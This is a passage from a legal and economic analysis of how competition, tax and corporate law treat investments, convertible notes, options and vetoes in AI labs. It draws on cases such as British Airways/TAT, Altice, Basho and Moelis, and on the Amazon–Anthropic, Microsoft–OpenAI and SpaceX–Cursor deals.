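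The second risk was that developers would find it hard to leave. OpenAI's public code suggests it was still moving to Azure 17 months after it agreed to do so. Software written for one company's chips may not work on another's, and Amazon and Google rent out their own chips only through their own clouds.

The third was that cloud companies would learn things that their competitors could not. They get information from their partners, and they can also see how much customers use each model on their platforms, including models from developers in which they have no stake. At least one company used such data in its business decisions.

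These findings are useful evidence of how the partnerships worked, but the staff said they were not assessing whether anyone broke the law. OpenAI's contracts have also become much less restrictive since 2024.

All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but according to Weber and Levesque, the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, thought the section on future risks was too speculative for such a quick and narrow study. Ferguson became chair of the FTC days later. Weber and Levesque think the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation is changing the agency's priorities. Vaithyanathan's August 2026 survey of enforcement mentions no American case against any of the three partnerships. Apart from the study, her only American example is a Senate request for information about an agreement between the chip companies Nvidia and Groq.

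### Partnerships that merger law misses

Vaithyanathan counts eight deals between AI companies and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all of the deals fell outside merger law. She argues that merger law is poorly suited to power that builds up through many small stakes and contracts. The same few companies supply money and compute to most of the leading labs, and new labs must seek funding from their competitors' partners. By the time officials can act against harmful conduct, the labs may be too dependent on these companies to leave them.

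Brazil has a partial answer, because its authority can choose to review deals below the usual revenue thresholds. It used this power to review Microsoft's deal with the AI start-up Inflection, in which Microsoft hired the chief executive and other staff and licensed Inflection's technology without buying the company. The authority thought the arrangement resembled an ordinary acquisition in substance. This discretion makes the thresholds harder to evade, but it leaves investors unsure which deals officials will review.

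Vaithyanathan's use of OpenAI as an example is less convincing. She argues that OpenAI never became independent of Microsoft, and that its dependence was only converted into a 27% stake and new contracts. But Microsoft has since given up most of its exclusive rights, and a stake without board seats does not make a company dependent. Anthropic fits her argument better because it buys compute from three companies that are also its shareholders, resellers and competitors. None of its contracts with them is exclusive, so the concern is their combined effect.

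Groza, in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, published by Stanford Law School, agrees that the larger concerns are about the market as a whole rather than one partner's power over another. She thinks that the CMA was right not to treat the Microsoft partnership as a merger and that merger control should not be the main tool for such deals. In her view, no meaningful tool exists for collaborations that are neither mergers nor cartels.

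That goes too far, because the rules on restrictive agreements apply to contracts between a supplier and its customer as well as to cartels. They work less well against a non-voting stake that comes with no restrictions, even though such a stake could weaken the investor's incentive to compete. Groza suggests looking at how companies design their partnerships. She would see little reason to worry if the deals were not exclusive and any start-up could get similar access to compute. Officials could check both conditions without deciding whether one company controls the other.

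### Whether wider review would deprive labs of capital

The main objection to wider review is that AI companies need large investors, and few investors have both the money and the computing capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that training a single model would cost about $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. According to Groza, large technology companies supplied two-thirds of the money that AI start-ups raised in 2023. If each of these investments needed approval, some would come late and others might not happen.

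A slow review can harm a lab even if officials approve every deal. Suppose a lab has $2.4 billion in the bank and spends $400 million more each month than it earns. It would run out of money in six months, so a nine-month review could force it to cut research or accept worse terms from another investor. Vaithyanathan, who favours wider review, accepts that a test broad enough to cover dispersed influence would also cover ordinary investments.

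Groza adds that partnerships may reduce the number of mergers, because companies that can share resources by contract have less reason to buy each other. She gives the example of biotechnology, where four of the eight most valuable companies in 1994 were among the eleven with the most research collaborations. This is weak evidence that collaboration caused their success, because valuable companies also attract more partners.

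Investment in AI companies has grown despite the reviews so far. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, three months after the CMA opened an investigation into their partnership, and both Amazon and Google committed much larger sums in 2026. But no authority blocked these investments or attached conditions to them. The record shows that investors will tolerate some scrutiny, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a serious risk of prohibition.

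The largest labs also depend less on cloud companies for money than they did. OpenAI has raised money from SoftBank and others, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Wider review would probably be hardest on smaller labs, which have fewer alternatives. But early review could also do the most good for these labs, because they have not yet built their systems around one supplier.

Requiring companies to report partnerships, but not to wait for approval, would avoid much of this problem. A lab could receive the money immediately, and officials would learn of the deal in time to act. They could challenge it later under a rule like section 7 if evidence of harm appeared. Investors would bear the risk of having to sell their stakes, as du Pont eventually had to sell its General Motors stock, and they might demand better terms. A lab that needs cash within months might still prefer those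 terms to a long wait for approval.

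## Whether an unexercised option counts as control

When a deal includes an option, a duty to report or review it could start when the investor gets the right to buy shares or when the investor uses that right. Years can pass in between, and the investor may never buy. Merger authorities generally wait for the purchase, but tax authorities often count the shares from the day the investor gets the right, especially where a taxpayer could save money by holding an option instead of the shares.

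### Why merger officials wait

According to the European Commission (2008), an option to buy or convert shares cannot by itself give sole control unless its holder will exercise it in the near future under a legally binding agreement. Suppose a cloud company holds an option over 60% of a lab's votes. The option can give it control now if it has signed a contract to exercise it in three months, but not if it has only told its shareholders that it expects to do so.

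Similarly, if companies begin by sharing control but a binding agreement will soon give one of them sole control, the Commission may treat that company as the sole controller from the start. It used to accept periods of shared control of up to three years but now generally allows no more than one, because a longer period can affect the market.

In the leading case, British Airways agreed in 1992 to buy 49.9% of the French airline TAT European Airlines from its parent, TAT, which kept 50.1%. British Airways could buy the rest at any time until 1 April 1997, and TAT could force it to do so on that date. In *British Airways / TAT* (1992), the European Commission disregarded both options because nobody could be certain that either company would use them. It found that the two companies had joint control because major decisions needed the vote of at least one director from each side.

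Air France, a competitor, argued in court that British Airways had sole control and was bound to buy the remaining shares, because its option expired on the day that EU airlines gained the right to fly domestic routes in each other's countries. In *Société Anonyme à Participation Ouvrière Compagnie Nationale Air France v Commission* (1994), the Court of First Instance rejected the argument because British Airways had not exercised the option when the Commission made its decision, and Air France had not shown that British Airways meant to. The court called the purchase hypothetical and held that the Commission must judge a merger on the facts at the time of notification.

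The judges did not discuss how the two options worked together. If both had the same price, one side would nearly always have had a reason to complete the sale. British Airways would have wanted to buy if the shares were worth more than that price, and TAT would have wanted to sell if they were worth less. The sale would therefore have been more likely than calling it "hypothetical" suggests. But it was more than four years away, so it would still fail the Commission's present test.

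Officials have better evidence if they review a purchase when the option is exercised rather than in advance. In 1992 nobody knew how many airlines would be flying between Paris and London in 1997. The Commission told the court that British Airways would have to notify it again if the airline moved from joint to sole control, and that the Commission might then reach a different conclusion or impose new conditions.

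The Commission accepts that an unexercised option, together with other facts, can show in exceptional circumstances that someone already has factual control, and cites Ford's relationship with the car rental company Hertz as an example. It can also consider an option when it assesses the competitive effects of a related merger, as it did when the energy company E.ON bought businesses from the Hungarian oil and gas group MOL.

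The US premerger rules also defer the question until conversion. An investor holding convertible notes has to report only when it is about to convert them into voting shares, and then only if the holding is large enough. Amazon and Google therefore did not have to report their convertible notes in Anthropic when they bought them. An investor may still have influence before it converts, even though it is exempt from reporting.

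### Tax rules that count the shares at once

Section 318 of the US tax code has almost the opposite effect. For the provisions that use it, the section treats someone with an option to acquire stock as already owning that stock, even if the holder doesn't intend to exercise the option or lacks the money to do so.

Tax authorities use this rule to decide whether a company that buys back its own shares has really reduced the seller's stake. Suppose a woman owns 30 of a company's 100 shares and has an option to buy 40 more from her business partner. The company buys back 10 of hers. Without the option, her stake falls from 30% to about 22%, a large enough drop for the authorities to treat the payment as a sale and tax only her gain. With the option, it falls from 70% to about 67%. She still has a majority, so they would ordinarily tax the payment as a dividend. If the option did not count, she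 could sell shares on paper while keeping the right to take them back.

Canada and the United Kingdom have comparable rules. To decide whether a person and a company are related, Canada's Income Tax Act treats someone with a contractual right to acquire shares as if they owned them, even if they cannot use the right until later. The rule excludes rights that depend on an individual's death, bankruptcy or permanent disability. UK corporation tax law counts a person as controlling a company if they are entitled to acquire most of its votes, now or at a future date. It uses this definition to identify companies that a small group controls, which face special rules on loans to their owners.

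Canada takes a narrower approach to the tax-loss restrictions at issue in *Deans Knight*. An unexercised right counts only if one of the main purposes of getting it was to avoid those restrictions or similar limits. Even if Matco's convertible debenture had met that test, it would not have given Matco control, because conversion carried only 35% of the votes.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), US tax authorities normally ignore options, warrants and debts convertible into stock when deciding which companies belong to a consolidated group. The Internal Revenue Service's *Final Regs Defining Affiliated Group* covers all three together. Companies in a consolidated group file one tax return, so one company's losses reduce the tax on another's profits. To include a subsidiary, the parent generally needs at least 80% of its votes and value. The authorities count an option as exercised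 only if its exercise is reasonably certain and using it in place of stock could be expected to eliminate a substantial amount of tax.

For example, a parent owns 85 of a subsidiary's 100 shares, each worth $50. The subsidiary loses $200 million a year, which saves the parent $42 million in tax at the 21% federal rate. The parent sells an outsider an option to buy 40 of its shares for $1 each, and the outsider pays nearly the full value of the shares for the option. The outsider will almost certainly exercise it. If the authorities treat the option as exercised, the parent owns 45% and can no longer use the losses. If the outsider had instead paid a small fee for the right to buy at $100 a share, it would be far from certain to exercise the option, and the parent would keep the subsidiary in its group.

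### How section 382 works

Section 382 is the rule most relevant to a young AI company, because such companies often lose money for years before they make a profit. It limits how much income a company can shelter with old losses after an ownership change. A change happens when the stakes of shareholders who own at least 5% rise by a combined total of more than 50 percentage points above their lowest level in the past three years. Stakes are measured by value, so non-voting shares generally count if they share in the company's growth. After the change, the yearly limit is the company's value just before it, multiplied by an interest rate the government publishes.

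Suppose a lab has $1.5 billion of past losses and 100 million shares worth $20 each, all held by its founders. An investor buys 60 million new shares for $1.2 billion, which gives it 37.5% of the company. It also gets an option to buy another 90 million new shares at $25 each. If the investor exercises the option, it will have 150 million of 250 million shares, or 60%.

If the option counts from the start, the investor's stake has risen by 60 points and the lab has had an ownership change. With a government rate of 4%, the lab can then use only $80 million of its old losses a year (4% of $2 billion), so using them all would take almost 19 years. If the option does not count, the stake has risen by 37.5 points and this section sets no limit. Another rule still lets losses offset at most 80% of income, so a lab that earns $500 million in a year can deduct $400 million and owes $21 million in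 federal tax. After an ownership change, it can deduct only $80 million and owes about $88 million.

The date of exercise also matters. If the investor exercises after two years, its stake has gone from zero to 60% within the three-year window, so exercise triggers an ownership change. But if the shares have risen to $50 by then, the lab's 160 million shares are worth $8 billion, and the yearly limit is $320 million instead of $80 million. If the investor waits until more than three years after its first purchase, its lowest stake in the window is 37.5%. Exercise then adds only 22.5 percentage points, so there is no ownership change unless other large holders have also increased their stakes.

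According to the Internal Revenue Service's *Final Regs on Exceptions From Options Attribution Rules*, its temporary regulations of 1987 dealt with this problem by treating options as exercised, with some exceptions, if doing so produced an ownership change. A committee of New York tax lawyers objected. Feiner, in *Tax Section Report 751*, called the rules complex and "often perverse", and said they recorded ownership changes that did not match who really owned the company or was likely to own it. Under a rule like that, the lab above would lose most of its deductions immediately, even if the investor never bought another share.

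The present rule reverses the starting point. The Internal Revenue Service (2004) does not treat an option as exercised unless, on the day someone issues or transfers it, it meets one of three tests. All three require that a principal purpose of the option was to avoid or soften the effect of an ownership change. They differ in what else must be true:

| Test | What else must be true | How the lab's option might meet it |
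|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Before exercise, the holder gets a substantial part of what an owner would have | The investor pays most of the price in advance, so it gains or loses with the share price |
| Control | The holder would own more than 50% if it exercised all its options | The investor would own 60% |
| Income | The option helps the company to create income or value before exercise | The lab sells a long licence for cash now and sets the income against its losses |

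The investor in the example meets the numerical part of the control test, so the outcome depends on purpose. The Federal Register (1994) lists a capital contribution to the company in connection with the option as one sign of an improper purpose, so the investor's $1.2 billion payment to the lab counts against them. But a lab that needs the money to buy compute has an ordinary reason to raise it. Its advisers would still have to show why the investor wanted an option over the other 90 million shares instead of buying them immediately.

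The three tests removed a harsh automatic result but made the outcome less certain. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) still requires the lab to check for an ownership change every time it issues an option, and the lab must now judge its own motives as well. A company that gets the answer wrong may find out years later, when the authorities examine a return in which it claimed the losses.

### Amazon's notes in Anthropic

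Amazon has held some of its Anthropic notes since 2023 without converting them. Anthropic marketed its IPO at $70 to $78 a share. At the lower conversion price of about $2.09 a share, a $1,000 note would become about 478 shares, worth $33,500 to $37,300 in that range. At the higher conversion price of about $5.05, it would become about 198 shares, worth $13,900 to $15,400. Anthropic's shares would have to fall more than 90% from that range before Amazon would prefer repayment.

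In financial terms, the notes are already much like shares. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls them "de facto converted". Both Anthropic's and Amazon's accounts reflect the notes' rising value. Anthropic recorded a charge of about $72 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because the notes and similar instruments had become more valuable. According to INDmoney, Amazon valued its notes at $97.9 billion in June and its non-voting preferred stock in Anthropic at another $92.5 billion.

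Working out the number of shares behind each percentage reconciles Amazon's 12% limit on conversion with the 14.7% stake reported in Anthropic's November filing and the 23.8% that the filing gives for full conversion.

Clubic reports that Amazon would receive 1.92 billion shares, which implies a total of about 13.1 billion after the IPO. According to Asianet Newsable, full conversion would give Amazon about 3.48 billion shares, or 1.56 billion more. Adding the extra shares brings the total to 14.6 billion, of which Amazon would hold 23.8%. The higher percentage therefore includes the shares Amazon would get by converting its remaining notes, but not those other noteholders would get by converting theirs.

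Amazon's 1.92 billion shares would still be 13.1% of this larger total. The total would have to be at least 16 billion for Amazon to hold no more than 12%. Clubic also reports that Anthropic would be worth about $1,405 billion at $78 a share on a diluted basis, which counts shares the company may have to issue later. That implies about 18 billion shares, of which Amazon would hold 10.7%. A cap that uses such a diluted count would fit the reported stake.

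| Total used | Shares (billions) | Amazon's 1.92 billion as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence after the IPO | 13.1 | 14.7% |
| Those plus Amazon's unconverted notes | 14.6 | 13.1% |
| Smallest total that fits a 12% cap | 16.0 | 12.0% |
| Diluted total implied by the $1,405 billion valuation | 18.0 | 10.7% |

Using the diluted total, Amazon could have converted about 240 million more shares before reaching 12%. The contract may use a somewhat smaller total, or Amazon may have chosen to stop early. It is also possible that the cap restricts only conversions and that Amazon bought other shares outright. Amazon invested $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but at that May's valuation of $965 billion, this would have bought only about 1% of the company, less than the 2.7-point gap. Amazon may have paid a lower price for some of the shares, though. Google's figures don't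 settle the matter, because its stake is below its 14.99% cap on all of these totals.

If Amazon can waive the cap at will, the cap does not restrict Amazon much. But Clubic, citing Bloomberg, reports that Amazon has promised to keep the cap, which would make it a more serious constraint.

Even without the cap, conversion would bring Amazon no ordinary votes, because its notes convert into Class N shares. At the IPO price of $83, the 1.56 billion extra shares would be worth about $130 billion, but Amazon still could not vote for directors. The notes therefore add nothing to Amazon's power over Anthropic under the EU test, however certain conversion is. Converting them also would not increase Amazon's share of the voting securities that determine control under the US premerger rules.

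A minor exception is that Delaware law gives even non-voting shares a vote on charter amendments that would harm their own rights, which need approval from a majority of the class. Amazon would have 33.9% of Class N after the IPO. If it converted everything and nobody else did, it would have about 48% and could block such an amendment with the support of almost any other holder. This vote would protect the value of Amazon's shares but would not give Amazon a say over which models Anthropic builds.

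The notes matter more for tax. Section 382 counts stakes by value, so full conversion would raise Amazon's stake by about nine percentage points towards the 50-point threshold for an ownership change. That would not cause one by itself, but the rule adds up increases by all the larger holders, and Anthropic has recently issued stock to several new investors.

### SpaceX and Cursor

An option to buy a whole company, including its voting rights, is different. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, gained the right to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion later in the year. If SpaceX chose not to buy, it would pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* reports that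 this work included sharing compute and developing models together.

The $10 billion payment made a purchase more likely. SpaceX would have to pay that much if it walked away, so buying Cursor would cost it only $50 billion more. If Cursor had been worth $55 billion to SpaceX in June, a simple option at $60 billion would not have been worth exercising, but under this contract buying would have been $5 billion better than walking away.

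SpaceX announced on 16 June, eight weeks after the option became public, that it would buy Cursor. Quartz (2026) reports that Cursor's shareholders were to receive SpaceX stock, at a rate based on the stock's average price over the seven trading days before closing. The purchase still needed regulatory approvals. Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, expected it to close in the third quarter (*Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026).

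Under the EU approach, the option alone did not give SpaceX control in April, because no binding agreement required it to buy. A binding agreement followed in June, but officials could still review the purchase before SpaceX took ownership. This seems to support waiting until an option is exercised, because the option did not let SpaceX avoid review. But by June the companies had been sharing compute and developing models together for eight weeks. If an authority had blocked the purchase, it would have had to decide separately what to do about that work, and Cursor might have been less able to continue on its own than it was in April.

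### The option in the invented case

The investor in the opening example has an option to buy new shares carrying 60% of the lab's votes. The table covers only this option, not the budget veto or the right to repayment.

| Rule | Does the option count now? | Result for the investor |
|---|---|---|
| EU merger law | No; no binding agreement requires the investor to exercise it soon | No control from the option, though officials may weigh it with the other rights |
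| US premerger reporting | No | It must report before it exercises, if the deal is large enough |
| Delaware corporate law | Probably not; the shares do not yet exist and carry no votes | Not a controlling stockholder |
| US section 318 | Yes | The tax authorities treat it as owning about 60% |
| US consolidated groups | Only if exercise is reasonably certain and the option saves substantial tax | No effect, because 60% is below the required 80% |
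| US section 382 | Only if avoiding an ownership change was a principal purpose | If it counts, the 60-point rise is an ownership change |
| Canadian rules on related persons | Yes | It controls the lab for those rules |
| UK rules on closely held companies | Yes | It controls the lab for those rules |

These answers conflict less than they appear to. Section 318 and the Canadian and UK rules stop taxpayers from using options to hide stakes they could take up at any time. Counting too many options under these rules may mean that a taxpayer pays more tax. If merger officials counted every option, companies would have to seek approval for purchases that might never happen, and officials would have to predict market conditions years in advance.

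The investor's real power before exercise depends mostly on how the share price compares with the option price. Suppose the lab's 100 million shares are worth $200 each, $20 billion in all, and the option price is also $200. The investor would pay $30 billion for 150 million new shares. That money would go into the lab, making it worth $50 billion, so the investor's 60% would be worth the $30 billion it had paid, and it would gain only control. If the shares had first risen to $600, the investor would pay the same $30 billion for 60% of a $90 billion company, a stake worth $54 billion. The directors would then have good reason to expect it to exercise the option, and they might start to defer to it before it did.

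If the shares had instead fallen to $100, the investor would have to pay $30 billion for a stake worth $24 billion. It would exercise the option only if control were worth at least $6 billion to it, so the directors could more safely ignore the investor. The same option can therefore give its holder considerable influence one year and almost none the next, even if the contract doesn't change.

Merger review weakens the investor's position further, because a large company may have to wait months for approval before it can take the shares. An investor that needs no approval and can buy far below the market price is in a much stronger position, because it could replace the board within days. Under the EU rule, that investor might still not count as having control unless the Commission used its exception for options that combine with other facts. The budget veto and the repayment right would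 then matter.

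## Whether a veto counts as control

The investor in the invented case gets no votes from its option until it pays for the shares, but it can veto the lab's budget as soon as the contract starts. In EU merger law, the power to block certain decisions can count as control even if the holder never uses it. Delaware courts have treated a veto as an ordinary contract right unless its holder combines it with other pressure to force a deal on the company.

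### Protecting an investment or setting strategy

An investor can lose money through decisions unrelated to how well managers run a company. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a lab, and the lab issues new shares whose holders receive the first $500 million from any sale. If the lab later sells for $600 million, the fund gets a tenth of the remaining $100 million, or $10 million, instead of $60 million. A veto over issuing such shares lets the fund prevent this but gives it no say in which models the lab builds.

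A veto over a company's budget gives its holder a say in the company. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) gives the example of two companies that each own half of a joint venture and control it jointly, because each can block its business plan, budget or appointment of senior managers. The table lists the distinctions in the European Commission's guidance, with examples from an AI lab.

| Subject of the veto | Does it normally give control? | Example |
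|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Yes | The lab may not replace its chief executive without consent |
| Budget | Yes | The lab may not raise its spending from $2 billion to $3 billion without consent |
| Business plan | Yes, if the plan is detailed; general aims count for less | The plan sets which models the lab will release and when |
| Investments | Sometimes; it depends on the threshold and the market | The lab needs consent to sign a large data-centre contract |
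| Matters specific to a market, such as technology | Sometimes, if they are important to competition there | The lab needs consent to change the chips it trains on |
| Issuing or cancelling shares | No | The lab may not issue senior shares without consent |
| The company's constitution | No | The lab may not change its charter without consent |
| Sale or winding up | No | The lab may not close down without consent |

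A holder doesn't need all the vetoes that give control, and one can be enough.

Vetoes over investments are the hardest to classify for AI companies. A veto that applies only to exceptionally large investments is usually close to an investor protection, because the company can still make its normal spending decisions alone. But a lab may sign only one compute contract above $1 billion in a year, and that contract determines how large a model it can train. A threshold high enough to exclude a supermarket chain's normal spending could therefore give a cloud company a veto over a lab's main strategic decision.

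Other authorities also distinguish vetoes over how a business is run from vetoes that only protect a minority investor. According to the law firm Werksmans, South Africa's draft guidelines treat a minority shareholder's veto over annual budgets, business plans or senior managers as negative control, but not a veto over winding up. Turkey's guidelines, as described by the law firm Erdem & Erdem, list the budget, the business plan and major investments as matters where a veto can give control. In one example in the US foreign-investment rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a foreign company buys 13% of an American business and appoints one of its seven directors. It does not have control if its only other rights are the listed minority protections. In another example, a foreign investor has control because it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives.

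Companies broadly accept this line too. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, has recommended that all countries use a change of control as the trigger for merger review. It would define control as the possibility of decisive influence over matters such as the choice of chief executive, annual budgets and strategic investments (ICC, 2025).

### Altice and PT Portugal

The leading EU case on vetoes arose from the telecoms group Altice's agreement, on 9 December 2014, to buy the Portuguese operator PT Portugal outright for €7.4 billion. EU law required Altice to notify the European Commission and wait for approval before taking control. Lawyers call breaking these rules "gun jumping".

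Buyers normally restrict what a company may do between signing and completion because they have already agreed a price. If PT Portugal had signed a series of loss-making ten-year contracts in those months, Altice, its buyer, would have borne the losses. But Altice's contract restricted PT Portugal more than this risk required. According to LexBlog, one restriction covered a broad range of PT Portugal's contracts above €1 million. That threshold was about 0.04% of the company's 2014 turnover, which Bird & Bird's *Gun jumping* gives as €2,533 million. The same share of Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in the first half of 2026, would be about $13 million, and a company that spends billions on compute signs many contracts larger than that.

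In 2018 the Commission fined Altice €124.5 million, half for failing to notify before it took control and half for not waiting for approval. As Röhrig, Dankerl and Sielmann (2024) explain, the Commission objected to the vetoes and to the exchange of sensitive information between the companies. It asked whether Altice could exercise decisive influence, regardless of whether it had used its veto on a particular occasion.

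The EU's General Court upheld this approach in 2021. Cuatrecasas' *The General Court of the European Union upholds the fine* (2021) calls the ruling highly significant because it confirmed that the mere possibility of decisive influence can break the rules. The court reduced the fine for late notification by 10%, to about €56 million, because Altice had contacted the Commission before signing. Macfarlanes' *Don't jump the gun* reports that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reduced it again to €52.9 million in November 2023 but otherwise largely dismissed Altice's appeal. This left Altice's fines at about €115 million in total.

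JD Supra's *ECJ's gun jumping ruling* warns buyers that vetoes could be enough for control even if they never use them. That may be right, but Altice did more than hold unused vetoes. Cleary Gottlieb's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altices Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023) notes that the court confirmed Altice had both acquired and exercised decisive influence. Altice had also agreed to buy the whole company, so nobody could argue that its influence would soon end. A cloud company that held a similar veto over an AI lab for two years, with no agreement to buy it, could argue that its influence was temporary.

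### How a fund used its veto at Basho

Delaware's main case on vetoes began with a veto that the EU would class as an investor protection. Basho Technologies made database software, spent more than it earned and needed new money at least once a year. In June 2012 Georgetown, an investment fund run by Chester Davenport, invested $5 million and gained the right to name a second director alongside Davenport, who was already on the board. Basho also agreed not to issue stock ranking equal to or above the new shares without the consent of holders of a majority of them. Georgetown held that majority, which gave it the veto.

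Davenport saw that he could use this veto to take over the company. He wrote that the deal had made Georgetown "the sole life line of the Company for money", and he planned to demand full control when Basho next ran short of cash. In *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC* (2018), Vice Chancellor Laster described how Georgetown dealt with every other source of funding.

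| Date | Offer to Basho | Georgetown's response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | $10 million from Updata, a venture capital firm | Refused consent and offered a loan instead |
| October 2012 | $3.75 million from Tokyo Electron, a customer | Opposed it until Basho had accepted the loan |
| October 2013 | A joint investment with NewSpring, another venture firm | Rejected it as too attractive to the new investors |
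| November 2013 to January 2014 | $12.5 million from Southeast, later raised to $27.5 million | Alternated between support and hostility until a key Southeast investor pulled out |

The loan also gave Georgetown a way to put pressure on Basho. Georgetown had promised to lend up to $1.5 million a month, within fifteen business days of each request. It paid the first instalment on time but took seven or eight weeks to pay each of the next three in full. Davenport told a colleague that he was delaying the payments to "force Management to cooperate".

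In November 2013 Georgetown offered to invest $10.025 million and gave Basho 72 hours to answer. Of this, $2.575 million was new cash and the rest was the loan converted into shares. In a sale, Georgetown would receive three times its investment, about $30 million, before the ordinary stockholders got anything. It would also choose five of the seven directors. A board committee rejected the offer, and Davenport threatened to stop the loan. The committee then changed its mind, although negotiations with Southeast continued.

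Davenport admitted at trial that Southeast's offer was better. In December he had written that Georgetown should hold back its demands until Basho had no time left to make a deal with anyone else. On 17 January 2014 the Southeast deal collapsed, Basho's chief executive resigned, and its chairman believed the company could not make its next payroll. Georgetown sent a slightly milder version of its offer that night and gave the board less than 20 hours to respond. The board accepted, which gave Georgetown a majority of the votes and the right to appoint most of the directors.

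Georgetown had no majority before that deal, and the suing stockholders did not claim that it controlled Basho's business generally. Laster held that a stockholder can owe duties for a single transaction if it actually controls the board's decision on that transaction. The ability to control the decision is not enough in Delaware, though it is in EU merger law. He based his finding of control on Georgetown's refusals and late loan payments, false statements about negotiations, pressure on managers, influence over the investment bank advising Basho, and threats and deadlines. Georgetown's stake and two board seats supported the finding.

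Laster added that the veto might not have mattered much at a profitable company or one that could borrow. He also reassured venture capital funds that he would not have found control if Georgetown had only used its consent right.

Because Georgetown controlled the transaction, it and Davenport had to prove that the terms were entirely fair, and they could not. Laster ordered them to pay $17,490,650 for the harm the deal had caused. He awarded a further $2,778,228 against them and a Georgetown employee for self-dealing after the takeover. *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Minority Shareholder Liable as Controlling Shareholder* (Mundiya, Seidel and colleagues, 2018) reports a total of about $20.3 million before interest. Basho had entered receivership in 2016 and its shares were worthless. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

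A fund in Georgetown's position might now escape part of this liability, because section 144 treats a minority stockholder as a controller only if it holds at least a third of the votes. Davenport would not escape it, because he owed duties as a director regardless of his fund's stake. Stockholders would have a harder case against an investor that had the same vetoes but no representative on the board.

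### *Moelis* and vetoes granted by contract

The outcome in *Basho* depended on how an investor used a veto whose validity nobody disputed. Another Delaware case concerned whether a company could grant someone a wide set of vetoes by contract at all. One day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement that required its board to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for eighteen categories of action. The company also had to help him choose a majority of the board even if he held less than half of the votes, according to Morris James' *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* (2024).

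A pension fund that owned shares argued that this breached the rule that directors manage a Delaware corporation. In February 2024 Laster agreed and held most of the provisions invalid because they were not in the company's charter. Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights* (2024) points out that most or all of them would have been valid in the charter. The founder would have had the same power either way, but a charter is a public document and stockholders ordinarily vote on changes to it, while directors can agree to a contract without a stockholder vote.

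Delaware's legislature soon amended section 122 of the corporation law to let companies give stockholders this kind of power by contract. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* describes the change as effectively making the case's main argument moot. The Delaware Supreme Court then reversed Laster's decision on 20 January 2026, ruling that the pension fund had sued too late, after waiting about nine years.

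The delay mattered because a court can refuse a late challenge to a voidable act but not to a void one, as O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*. The justices held that an act is void only if the company had no lawful way of achieving the same result. Moelis & Company could have done so by amending its charter, so the agreement was only voidable. Debevoise (2026) notes in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* that the court did not decide whether the provisions were valid when the company agreed to them.

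A Delaware corporation can therefore now give an investor broad vetoes without putting them in its charter, and those vetoes do not by themselves make the investor a controlling stockholder under section 144. An investor with 10% of a lab could hold approval rights as broad as Ken Moelis's and owe the other stockholders no duty of loyalty as a controller. Together, these two separate legal changes make vetoes a more attractive alternative to votes.

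### Holding a veto and leaving a company one choice

A veto gives its holder the most power when a company is short of money and the holder is also offering to supply it. Suppose a lab has $600 million and spends $100 million more each month than it earns. An early investor can veto any new senior shares. An outside fund offers $2 billion for senior shares worth 10% of the lab, and the early investor offers the same sum for 25%.

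If the early investor refuses consent to the outside fund, the board has up to six months to find someone else. If the investor refuses every other offer too, the board must eventually choose between the investor's terms and insolvency. At the outside fund's price the lab is worth $20 billion, so the extra 15% costs the existing stockholders about $3 billion. A lab that covered its costs could turn down both offers, and the same veto would be worth much less.

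The reasons for a refusal also matter. If the early investor objects only because the new shares would rank above its own, the lab can ask the outside fund to accept equal rank. The veto then works as an investor protection should. If the early investor rejects every offer except its own, whatever the terms, it is choosing the lab's owners and the price they pay.

Delaware's approach targets this conduct and leaves ordinary investors alone, but it depends on evidence that may not exist. Davenport described his plan in emails, but a more careful investor could have caused the same delay without writing anything down. EU officials don't need such evidence because they can assess a veto from its text, but companies must therefore seek approval for some vetoes that nobody would have misused. The EU approach may also miss a veto like Georgetown's, since a power to block senior shares is on the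 list of investor protections. The Commission's exception for dependence on a lender or supplier might cover such a case, but only if officials knew how little cash the company had.

### Microsoft's consent to OpenAI's restructuring

Microsoft's vetoes as an investor in OpenAI were mainly investor protections, but the CMA withheld the list of vetoes, so outsiders cannot check each one against the EU categories.

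One of these rights became important when OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation. In October 2024 OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the right as leverage over the restructuring to gain more influence over OpenAI. The CMA withheld the details of the right but called it a type of financial investor protection. It added that the way Microsoft may have used the right was consistent with a high degree of influence.

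OpenAI was not a neutral source, because it was renegotiating its contracts with Microsoft at the time. It had also told the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence it. But the CMA had read internal documents from both companies and concluded that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives.

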